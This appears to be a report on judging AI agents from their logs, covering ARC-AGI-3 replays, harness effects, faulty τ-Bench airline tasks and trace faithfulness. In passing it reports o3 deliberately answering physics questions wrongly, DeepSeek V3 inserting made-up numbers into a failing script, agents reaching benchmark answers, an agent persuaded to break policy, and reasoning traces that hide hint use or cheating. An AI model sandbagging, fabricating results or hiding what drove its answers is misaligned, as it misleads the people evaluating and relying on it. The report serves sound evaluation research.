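ARC Prize also found that the two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus discovered mechanics quickly but settled on false theories and acted on them confidently. GPT-5.5 produced more hypotheses, including some correct ones, but had trouble settling on any of them. In ar25 it identified the mirror effect, then kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi. In ka59 it identified the two targets and the second character, which was closer to the truth than Opus's theory, but it didn't commit to that interpretation either.

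The scores of 0.43% and 0.18% don't show this difference, and the two problems probably need different fixes. Opus would benefit from testing its theory before relying on it, and GPT-5.5 from acting on its best theory long enough to see whether it worked.

A difference in setup weakens this comparison. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning traces in ARC Prize's normal tests, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" meant to draw out fuller descriptions of its interpretation. This prompting may well have led it to produce more interpretations, which could explain some of the contrast. The official harness may also have contributed, since OpenAI later found that it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action.

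GPT-5.5 also did far better on the same games when it worked as a coding agent. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested it in eight setups, which differed in how the agent modelled the game and how much reasoning it did. GPT-5.5 finished every level of cd82 in all eight and every level of ka59 in six. In ARC Prize's replays, GPT-5.5 failed while using a particular harness, so those failures don't show that it couldn't understand these games.

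### Wrong beliefs in winning runs

By autumn 2026, agents were winning most of the public games, so analysts could study wins as well as failures. Liu and colleagues examined 119 winning runs, each of which completed a whole game. They counted a player as having recognised a rule only if it stated the rule correctly, or made a deliberate prediction or test whose result ruled out the other plausible explanations. Triggering the rule by accident or finishing the level was not enough. By this standard, Opus's win on the first level of ka59 would not have shown that it knew what a click does.

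The replay analysis found 593 cases in which an agent had accepted a false conclusion about a rule, about five per winning run. The agents later corrected 451 of them. The other 142, more than one per run on average, have no recorded correction, although these runs would have looked flawless on a leaderboard. Some of these errors may not have mattered for winning, and the agents may have corrected some without writing it down.

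People who won made such errors too, though Liu and colleagues recorded only 15 in 144 runs, and the players corrected 11 of them. The low count doesn't mean that people were that much more accurate, because people thinking aloud leave a lot unsaid, while the agents wrote notes and code full of precise claims that an analyst can check. But their errors do mean that a false belief somewhere in a winning run is poor evidence that the winner didn't understand the game. Whether the player noticed and corrected the belief matters more.

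An excellent run may also contain little evidence of understanding. GPT-6 Astra won all 25 public games with a harness that preserved its private reasoning, but Liu and colleagues could confirm that it had recognised only 41% of the main rules. With the standard harness, where it carried forward visible notes, it won only 12 games but showed evidence of recognising 78% of the rules it could have met. The 41% figure probably does not mean that Astra understood the games less well, since it won more of them. The visible evidence is impressive where it exists, as in the shorthand notes that ARC Prize examined.

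### Why the scores of working agents can mislead

Many agents do practical jobs such as customer service, and their logs are longer and messier than game replays. Kirgis and colleagues group the threats to the validity of tests for these agents by what people want to infer from the score: what the agent can do, whether it would be useful in practice, or whether it would be safe.

This report has described many ways a score can overstate an agent's capability, but logs also show ways it can understate it. Researchers at Transluce raised performance on a hacking test by 10% by installing missing software packages. AISI found that it had underestimated some models because the grader counted refusals as inability. In one log, o3 reasoned that good performance would be penalised, so it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly.

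An accurate score can also mislead people about an agent's usefulness or safety. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by METR in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the software fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests, often for reasons such as style or readability. They also mention customer-service agents that charged or refunded customers more than twice the correct amount. A benchmark that records only pass or fail scores such a mistake as zero, the same as a harmless one.

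### The airline benchmark

To show how log analysis should work, Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models on the airline part of τ-Bench. In this benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database, and books or changes flights according to a written policy. The usual measure of reliability is pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times in a row. If an agent made *n* attempts at a task and succeeded in *c* of them, the estimate for that task is

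C(*c*, 5) ÷ C(*n*, 5)

where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five of the *n* attempts. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. It is a demanding measure, since an agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would manage five in a row only about a third of the time.

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for studies of this kind. One is to decide in advance which inference to test, because this determines how much evidence is needed. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, but an estimate of how often it does so has to account for false alarms and missed cases. Here the aim was to test whether the score measured capability accurately. They also recommend checking that the log contains everything the analysis needs. For the airline tasks, this meant the policy, the whole conversation, the agent's submission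 and the answer key.

The next principle is to write a *rubric*, a step-by-step procedure for labelling runs, and check the labels against human judgement. Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, especially ones where the more capable agents did relatively worse, which is suspicious because better agents should usually do better. Under the rubric, a failed run counted as the benchmark's fault only if the agent had obeyed the policy and reasonably followed the customer's request, and a fault in the task was the best explanation for the failure. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric, and the researchers checked every task themselves.

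Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. In one of those last eight, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

The last principle is to compare the labels with the outcomes. When Kirgis and colleagues left out the faulty tasks, which made up half of the benchmark, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Including those tasks had therefore cut the average nearly in half. The two averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

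The 40.0% is not quite a corrected score, because nobody knows how the agents would have done on repaired versions of the other 25 tasks. The rubric was also applied only to failed runs, so any task removed by mistake would probably have been difficult, and removing it would have raised the average. But an independent review by Amazon flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of those 25, so such mistakes probably don't explain most of the rise.

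The human check mattered because the AI judges flagged many sound tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, 12 of which the researchers considered sound, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including nine sound ones. To the objection that using AI models to judge agents only moves the problem to the judges, Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That seems right, but the judges still need checking, since GPT-5's flags alone would have attributed problems to the benchmark in 70% of its tasks, when the careful figure was 50%.

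The researchers also looked at 13 of the sound tasks in which the customer pushes for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to be talked into breaking the policy. An airline choosing between them by score would have missed this difference.

### Shortcuts found by reading logs at scale

Kapoor and colleagues ran a much larger project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. There were too many logs for people to read, so for three of the benchmarks they used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches logs for behaviour that matches a rubric. The search covered 1,634 runs and looked for violations of instructions, tool errors, obstacles in the environment, recovery from mistakes, checking of results, and shortcuts.

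People then checked samples of what Docent had flagged. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, 87% of 49 flags for breaking instructions were correct. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, all 31 flags for checking results were correct. Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure how much Docent missed, because that would have meant reading long logs that contained no flags.

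Some of the shortcuts would have been hard to predict. On CORE-Bench, agents are supposed to run a paper's code and report the result. When o4-mini could not complete one set of simulations, it guessed which of two scheduling methods used more energy, based on how such methods usually behave. In another run, it searched the code for a graph's label instead of producing the graph. When a script failed to run, DeepSeek V3 edited it to include made-up numbers.

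On AssistantBench, agents came across the benchmark's own answers eight times, on the dataset site Hugging Face or in a research paper. In one case, GPT-4.1 found an answer in a summary of a paper, decided not to use it and went on with the task. An automatic check that flagged any agent that opened a page containing the answer would have wrongly counted this as cheating.

Kapoor and colleagues also found a serious fault in the logs of an agent that came with τ-Bench. Some of the worked examples in its prompt were actual test tasks. They discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on runs, and threw out all of the agent's results. The leaked tasks could raise the agent's scores on the airline benchmark, which also had faults that lowered scores.

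Rates like those in the next table are easier to interpret when they include both failed and successful runs.

| Benchmark | What Docent flagged | Share of failures | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broken instruction | 67.0% | 44.7% |
| AssistantBench | Obstacle in the environment | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| CORE-Bench | Broken instruction | 62.8% | 28.1% |
| CORE-Bench | Obstacle in the environment | 40.3% | 10.6% |
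| SciCode (scientific programming) | Tool error | 97.7% | 100% |

Almost every SciCode run contained a tool error, including all the successful ones, so the presence of a tool error doesn't explain why a run failed. On AssistantBench, however, obstacles such as browser crashes were far more common in failed runs, which suggests that many of those failures are weak evidence about the agent's ability.

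The 44.7% is more worrying for anyone who relies on the passes. On AssistantBench, a typical violation was giving an answer without finding support for all of it, such as naming the nearest bar and saying it had wheelchair access without checking. Some of those answers must have been right by luck or from memory. The CORE-Bench figure is less alarming because its rubric dealt with the format of the report, and an agent can understand a paper's code and still put a result under the wrong heading.

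### Why wins need inspection too

Analysts start with failures because somebody wants to fix them, while false passes attract no attention. At a high score such as 99.9%, there are hardly any failures to read, and the claim that the agent understands something rests almost entirely on its passes.

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined only the process behind each pass. It compared 1,136 successful runs on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified with maps of other successful runs on the same tasks. Each map has branches for different ways of solving the task, which avoids treating one reference solution as the only right one. A run lost points if it wandered, repeated failed edits without learning from them or skipped testing. The study classed 20.2% of the passes as "Ideal", 69.1% as "Solid" and 10.7% as "Lucky". The lucky share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across the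 eight models, and ranking them by quality instead of pass rate moved some by as many as five places.

"Lucky" here means that the agent worked badly, which isn't the same as misunderstanding the bug. A programmer who understands a problem may still go about fixing it badly. An original solution could also score poorly because it looks unlike the others. These labels help in choosing which runs to read, but someone still has to read those runs to judge what the agent understood.

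I think an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has shown ability of some sort, which is enough when people need only the result, but not when they use the win as evidence that the agent has understood something, as they did with Hans. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, and that this prediction depends on whether the agent's method would still work if the task changed slightly.

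### How many wins to read

Reading a modest random sample of wins can give a rough estimate of how many are sound. Suppose an agent passes 80% of a benchmark's tasks. An analyst draws 50 of its wins at random, reads them, and judges that in 36 the agent succeeded by means of the intended concept. That is 72%, but another sample of 50 would give a somewhat different figure. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

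( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

With *p* = 0.72, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the agent's wins that were sound runs from about 58% to 83%. Since the agent passed 80% of the tasks, it won soundly on roughly 47% to 66% of all tasks. Reading four times as many wins would roughly halve the width of the interval. Even if all 50 wins in the sample had been sound, up to about 6% of the agent's wins could still have been unsound.

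The sample has to be random for this to work. Picking out suspicious runs is a good way to find exploits, but the share of bad runs among them is a poor guide to the share among the rest. Comparing models or kinds of task requires a separate sample for each, because the rate can vary as much as it did between the models in *AgentLens*. Fifty wins on the same five tasks would also be less informative than fifty wins on different tasks, since an unnoticed shortcut in one task could affect ten wins.

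The interval accounts only for chance in which runs were sampled, not for mistakes by the reader, who may accept a well-written explanation too easily or miss a shortcut. Having two people read the same runs independently helps, and so does a written rubric that includes "cannot tell" as an option. Without that option, readers would have to guess a category for runs with little visible reasoning, like many of Astra's.

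An analyst who also reads a sample of failures can estimate the likelihood ratio. Suppose the agent shows a grasp of the concept in 10 of 50 failed runs, or 20%. Out of every 100 tasks, it then has the concept on about 61.6, passing 57.6 and failing 4. It lacks the concept on the other 38.4, passing 22.4 and failing 16. It therefore passes 94% of the time when it has the concept and 58% of the time when it lacks it, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. One more pass by this agent would be weak evidence that it had used the intended concept, even though it has the concept in most of its passes.

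## What a replay cannot show

A replay of an agent wandering through a game and writing muddled notes supports the conclusion that the model lacks the concept only if three conditions hold: the confusion came from the model and not from the harness, the notes reflect what guided the agent's moves, and the researcher has read the notes correctly. Events around ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 give reasons to doubt each of these conditions for at least some of the replays people have relied on.

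### What the harness threw away

By July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing mathematics problem and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, but it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's private games. OpenAI staff read some of its attempts and thought it "didn't appear too bright". It spent a long time on each action and made little progress.

GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it replies, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes at least one character, the model could see at most the last 42 frames.

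OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

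The drop in text supports OpenAI's explanation, because a model that remembers its earlier thinking has less to work out before each move. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and its article recommends its own API. The article also reports only the combined gain from the two settings, so the effect of each is unclear. Memory wasn't the model's only problem either, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

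### What this means for the May diagnosis

In a study of 160 replays, published that May, ARC Prize had blamed the models, concluding that GPT-5.5 couldn't settle on a theory and that Opus 4.7 settled on wrong ones. OpenAI later experimented with a newer model and didn't rerun either of the earlier two with the new settings. Its experiment therefore can't show that ARC Prize's conclusion was wrong, but it does offer another explanation for some of the behavior in the replays.

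The explanation fits GPT-5.5 best. In the game ar25, the model identified the mirror effect but then kept proposing other games it might be playing. A model that loses its reasoning after every action could easily do this, even if it would have stuck with the right idea had it kept that reasoning.

The limit on the history could also explain some of Opus's trouble, if the same limit applied to its runs. Opus identified the mirroring in ar25 at step 4 and the movable mirror axis at step 227. By then, the oldest frame in its history would have been from about step 185. Any information from step 4 would have remained available only if Opus had kept copying it into its replies.

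It's less clear whether Opus also lost its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the harness may have handicapped GPT-5.5 more than Opus, and the contrast ARC Prize drew between the two models is partly due to their different interfaces.

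However, forgetting is a poor explanation for Opus's mistake in ka59. Opus won the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character, and it carried a version of that belief into the next level. All 37 frames could have fit in the window. Opus might have kept the belief in a short note after losing the reasons to doubt it, but the simpler explanation is that it misunderstood the control.

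### The case for a plain harness

ARC Prize used such a simple harness because its official leaderboard is supposed to show how well a model handles problems that nobody prepared it for. *ARC-AGI-3* compares the model to a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time, with no briefing and no tools. If the model has a specialised harness, its score partly reflects the work of the people who built the harness.

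ARC Prize tested this before the launch by hiring researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then running the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. A Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87, but didn't improve its score on another, bp35. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to games their designers haven't seen.

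The two results don't quite support that conclusion, since neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked with. The harness therefore carried over to one new game, tr87, but not to another, bp35. The results do show that a score of zero can have different causes. Opus 4.6 could solve the tr87 variant with help that wasn't designed for that game. On bp35, the model may have lacked something the harness couldn't supply, or the harness may have been the wrong kind of help.

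The Duke harness let the model run Python code to search its own history, an aid that visitors to the testing centre don't get. But visitors keep their train of thought between key presses. The comparison with people therefore supports a ban on coaching much better than it supports discarding the model's reasoning.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made a similar distinction when he responded to OpenAI. As The Decoder reports, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. Different companies' models may therefore run under different settings. Chollet called this a potential parity issue but thought it acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

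ARC Prize now reports two scores. Its *standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its *provider adapter* uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and summarise long histories. The adapter seems the fairer test of whether a model can grasp a game's rules, because it removes a handicap unrelated to the rules. But the standard score also reflects a useful skill, which is deciding what to write down. A model that does this badly will have trouble with any job too long to fit in its memory.

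### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows how scores on the private games changed during 2026. The figures for Opus 5 come from The Decoder, and those for most of the autumn models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The rest come from ARC Prize, whose *Results* page lists the adapter score where there is one.

| When | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
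| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still an eightfold rise in two months.

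If the harness had caused all of the confusion in the earlier replays, a better model in the same harness would have been confused too. GPT-6 Astra did much better under the standard conditions, so some of the confusion probably came from the earlier models themselves. They may have been weak at keeping notes as much as at working out rules.

The harness can also change which model looks best. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by about 2 with the adapters. Anyone using these scores to judge which model understood the games better would reach a different conclusion depending on the setup.

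Harnesses that do more than preserve memory have had even larger effects. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with more reasoning and kept the better score, which accounts for part of the gain. They could also have studied the public games while they built the harness.

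Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol could probably work out the rules of these games, since Schema gave it a method but no rules for any particular game. A student who gets the right answer only when a teacher says "check your work" is able to solve the problem but isn't in the habit of checking. A replay of the student working alone would show only the missing habit.

NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from a baseline of 30% to 100% with a general coding agent, which completed all 183 public levels. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the 100% comes from the public games, while the official leaderboard that gave Opus 5 about 30% uses harder private ones.

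Good harnesses can also help smaller models perform well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's 2026 contest that ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses. Nobody has tested whether such a file would have helped GPT-5.5, but it directly addresses the tendency to return to theories that have already failed.

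### What Astra's replays showed

The replays of GPT-6 Astra looked very different from those of the spring. ARC Prize had seen other models write themselves notes, but found Astra's unusually precise. In the game s5i5, where the player adjusts coloured mechanisms around a hub, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This is a plan to change the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10 in three steps. Another note lists three controls and the coordinates to click for each. In the game wa30, a note records the turn number, the player's position and facing direction, and that the player is carrying nothing.

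Notes like these are better evidence than a general remark such as "I think I should rotate the object", because an analyst can check them against the game. If Astra writes that clicking a certain cell rotates the hub, the analyst can see whether the hub rotates when Astra clicks there.

It also played efficiently, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because an agent might solve a game but need much more exploration to do it. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing: once a leading model "understands" the mechanics (the quotation marks are ARC Prize's), it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

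This is good evidence that Astra worked out how the games behave. As far as anyone knows, the private games were new to it. Nobody told it the rules, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Astra also wrote down where the controls were, which an agent that had only memorised winning moves would have had no reason to do.

But the notes and the 96% efficiency figure come from different runs. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which depends on visible notes. The 96% comes from the adapter, which preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. Astra probably modelled the games in the same way in both, but its best play came with the least visible explanation. Liu and colleagues' analysis, which confirmed fewer recognised rules in Astra's more successful setup, ran into the same problem.

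The action count also doesn't show how much thinking Astra did between moves, which may have been far more than a person does. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. These prices measure different things, because ARC Prize was mostly paying people for their time.

The replays also don't show whether Astra had practised on similar games before the test. If it had, it could still understand the games, but the result would be weaker evidence that it can learn something unfamiliar.

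The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, accepted that Astra builds them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expects the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The question is fair even if the replays are impressive, because they show Astra using a correct model of a game with fixed rules and give little evidence of how it would react if a rule changed without notice.

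### Whether the trace matches the process

So far, this report has mostly taken the written notes at face value. But a model writes a reasoning trace before it acts, and the action may depend on something the trace leaves out.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen what looked like an ordinary argument for the answer.

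Models that cheated often left the cheating out of their reasoning too. The models in the ConceptARC study often stated a different kind of rule when given the same puzzle again.

A trace that doesn't match the model's actual process can mislead an analyst in two ways. It may give a plausible reason for a move that came from a shortcut. It may also leave out understanding that the model did use, so that a good move looks like a lucky guess. Experiments with hints mostly reveal the first kind of error, because the researchers know what the shortcut was. It's harder to test for understanding that a model has but that doesn't appear in its trace.

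Traces still have some value as evidence. A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without mentioning it, but it's much harder to carry out a plan over forty moves without recording the plan somewhere, especially when the harness discards everything the model doesn't write down. The standard harness's prompt includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Once a frame has dropped out of the history, the model can remember it only through these replies. The model relies on its notes to choose moves, so a wrong note should lead to wrong moves.

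ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort are interesting here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters. With the standard harness it matters a great deal, although Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. One possible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model with a little private reasoning does its thinking there, and the harness discards it. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, which may have another cause. If the explanation is right, the visible text contributed to Astra's performance in the runs with no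 reasoning effort.

A researcher could directly test whether Astra's notes guide its actions by swapping the coordinates of two controls in the notes and watching its next click. If Astra clicked the wrong control, the note must have guided the action. If it clicked the right one, it was relying on something else, such as the frames it could still see.

GPT-5.5's official score of 0.43% came from the standard setup on private games. The traces that ARC Prize analysed came from its separate "analysis mode", and the replays showed public games. The analysis may well describe GPT-5.5's typical weaknesses, but it doesn't explain the particular failures behind that score.

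### How an analyst can misread a replay

Even a complete and accurate trace needs interpretation. In the May study, the coding agent judged each run against one written strategy for the game. Whoever writes such a strategy already knows how the game works, but a model playing for the first time uses moves on ideas that someone who knew the rules would never try. This ordinary exploration can look like failure when compared with the strategy.

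People also explore when they learn a game. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes an optimal playthrough, by someone who already understands the game, from the best playthrough by people seeing it for the first time. The gap between the two reflects the effort of learning the rules. A fairer standard for a model's replay would therefore be a set of people's first attempts, including the unsuccessful ones. That comparison could show whether a false theory at step 30 is unusual or a normal part of learning.

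A single strategy may also leave out other good ways to think about a game. A model could describe a mechanic in unfamiliar terms that predict its behaviour just as well, and a judge looking for the expected words might mark this as a misunderstanding. The risk is probably small for a plain mistake like Opus's teleporting click, but it's larger for judgements such as whether a model "committed" to an idea.

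Model judges also make mistakes, and these matter more as agents improve. In Kirgis and colleagues' study of airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also 12 of the 25 sound ones. Suppose a judge with the same error rates checked 1,000 replays for misunderstandings. If 500 replays contained one, the judge would flag 460 of them and 240 of the others, so about two thirds of its flags would be correct. If only 100 did, it would flag 92 of them and 432 of the others, so only about 18% of its flags would be correct. The real error rates for judging comprehension could be better or worse. But a judge that was good enough for the spring's failures could be quite misleading about the autumn's wins, where real misunderstandings are presumably rarer. ARC Prize's manual check helps catch false alarms but not misunderstandings the judge missed.

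Human readers have a different weakness. They tend to interpret a model's behaviour as if a person had produced it. Spectators made a similar mistake with Clever Hans, thinking the horse hesitated because he was reconsidering his answer. When a person stares at a simple puzzle for a long time before each move, we reasonably suspect that they are lost. OpenAI's staff got the same impression when GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar, but much of the delay came from a harness that made it start again every turn. Ordinary experience wouldn't suggest that explanation, because a person would never be in that position.

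Lists of guesses are also easy to misread. When GPT-5.5 wrote that ar25 might be Tetris, it may have been confused or just listing possibilities. We can tell from what it did next. If it started playing as though blocks were falling, the analogy had affected its behaviour. ARC Prize's examples make it plausible that this happened, but a mention of Tetris doesn't establish it.

Astra's compact notes cover only positions, controls and plans. Because they look like an engineer's work, the same habit can lead a reader to credit the model with everything an engineer would know. A person who recorded a machine's state so neatly could probably also explain why it worked and what would break it. Astra may be able to do this too, but the notes don't show whether it can.

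An analyst's conclusions also depend on where they expect to find the fault. When people got stuck on a candidate game during development, ARC Prize watched the videos for unclear mechanics and sudden jumps in difficulty, and the developers revised the game. When models got stuck, it looked for flaws in the models. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and people had already shown that the games could be solved by the time the models played. But the same behaviour, such as repeatedly clicking on something that does nothing, could count as evidence against the game when a person does it and against the model when a model does it.

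## Testing comprehension by changing the task

A replay shows only what an agent did in the situations it met. If two rules lead to the same action in all of those situations, an analyst can't tell from the replay which one the agent followed. To find out, the analyst has to run the agent in a situation where the rules lead to different actions. Pfungst did this when he showed Hans cards that nobody else could see. Researchers did the same when they moved the coin in CoinRun to test an agent that had seemed to be looking for coins.

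### Finding a case where the rules disagree

In an invented game, the player stands in the middle row of a 5 by 5 grid, holding a red or a blue key. A red door is at one end of the row and a blue door is at the other, and each key opens only the door of the same colour. The designers have recorded an agent winning 20 levels. Whenever it had a red key, it started in column 2 and the red door was on the left. Whenever it had a blue key, it started in column 4 and the blue door was on the right.

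The agent may have learned to go to the door that matches its key, to go to the nearest door, or to go left with a red key and right with a blue one. Any of these rules would have won every level. The agent's first moves in two new levels, both with a red key, are enough to distinguish the three rules.

| Level (red key) | Go to the matching door | Go to the nearest door | Left for red, right for blue |
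|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded: start in column 2, red door on the left | left | left | left |
| New level A: start in column 4, red door on the left | left | right | left |
| New level B: start in column 4, red door on the right | right | right | left |

Only the matching rule leads the agent left in level A and right in level B. Suppose the agent's first move departs from its rule 5% of the time. If it goes left in level A, the odds of the matching rule over the nearest-door rule are multiplied by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The 20 recorded wins don't change those odds, and more wins of the same kind wouldn't either.

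The new levels can only distinguish between rules that somebody has thought of. Replays help because an odd move or a remark in a reasoning trace can suggest another rule worth testing.

### Making a game easier

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height by watching that paddle. Maps of the pixels that influence such an agent highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be following the ball.

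In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested for this kind of shortcut by simplifying Atari games. The games' source code is proprietary, so they made the changes by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game ran. In their version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the coconuts.

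The games were made easier because a lower score on a harder game is ambiguous. The agent might have been following the wrong rule, or it might have had the right rule and found the new game too difficult. If the score drops on an easier game, the second explanation is much less plausible.

Each agent had trained on its original game for 200 million frames. IMPALA held up best of the standard agents, but it still lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15 simplified games, after subtracting what random play would earn. About 130 people took the same test. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the changed version for 15. Average human scores rose substantially on 11 games and noticeably on two more. They fell slightly on Bank Heist and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze.

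These results are good evidence that the agents had not learned the games as people do, but changes probably hurt agents' performance less often than the results imply. Blüml and colleagues picked these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them. People played the changed version last, so practice may explain some of their improvement, and unlike the agents, they could keep learning during the test. But practice can't explain why the agents got worse at games that had become easier.

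Some agents receive a list of the objects on the screen and their positions instead of raw pixels. Changing the colours hardly affected these agents, but most changes to how the game worked still lowered their scores a lot. This suggests that an agent can represent a car without knowing what to do when the car stops.

All of these agents were fairly small networks trained on a single game, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the language-model agents of 2026. But the method also applies to them, because anyone who controls an environment can simplify it.

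### Setting the question after the exploration

An agent that knows its goal from the start may learn only what it needs to reach that goal. To avoid this, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose the WorldTest protocol in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. The agent first explores an environment with no goal or reward, and can reset it as often as it likes. When it decides it is ready, it is tested in a modified version of that environment. They compare the knowledge being tested to knowing your own kitchen, where you can guess what is happening inside a covered pot, notice that someone has moved the knives, and plan a meal you have never cooked.

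Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including Atari-like games and simulations of plant growth. Each world comes with three tests, which makes 129 tasks:

- *Masked frames.* The agent watches a sequence with parts of the picture hidden, and picks what belongs in the hidden part of the last frame from six options.
- *Change detection.* One rule changes while the agent is acting, and it has to report when. It gets partial credit for noticing late and none for naming a moment before the change.
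- *Planning.* The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resetting.

A stored sequence of winning moves doesn't help on the first two tests, because neither involves winning. Random guessing would get about one in six of the masked frames right, so a single pass on that test is fairly weak evidence. Before it explores, the agent knows which of the three tests is coming, but not which frames will be hidden or what arrangement it will have to produce.

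Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and ran five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human score was higher in every world and on every kind of test. Twenty people tried each problem, and the human score was the 80th percentile of their results, so it was above a typical participant's score. Warrier and colleagues chose this percentile because online participants vary so much in effort. Each model had only one try per problem.

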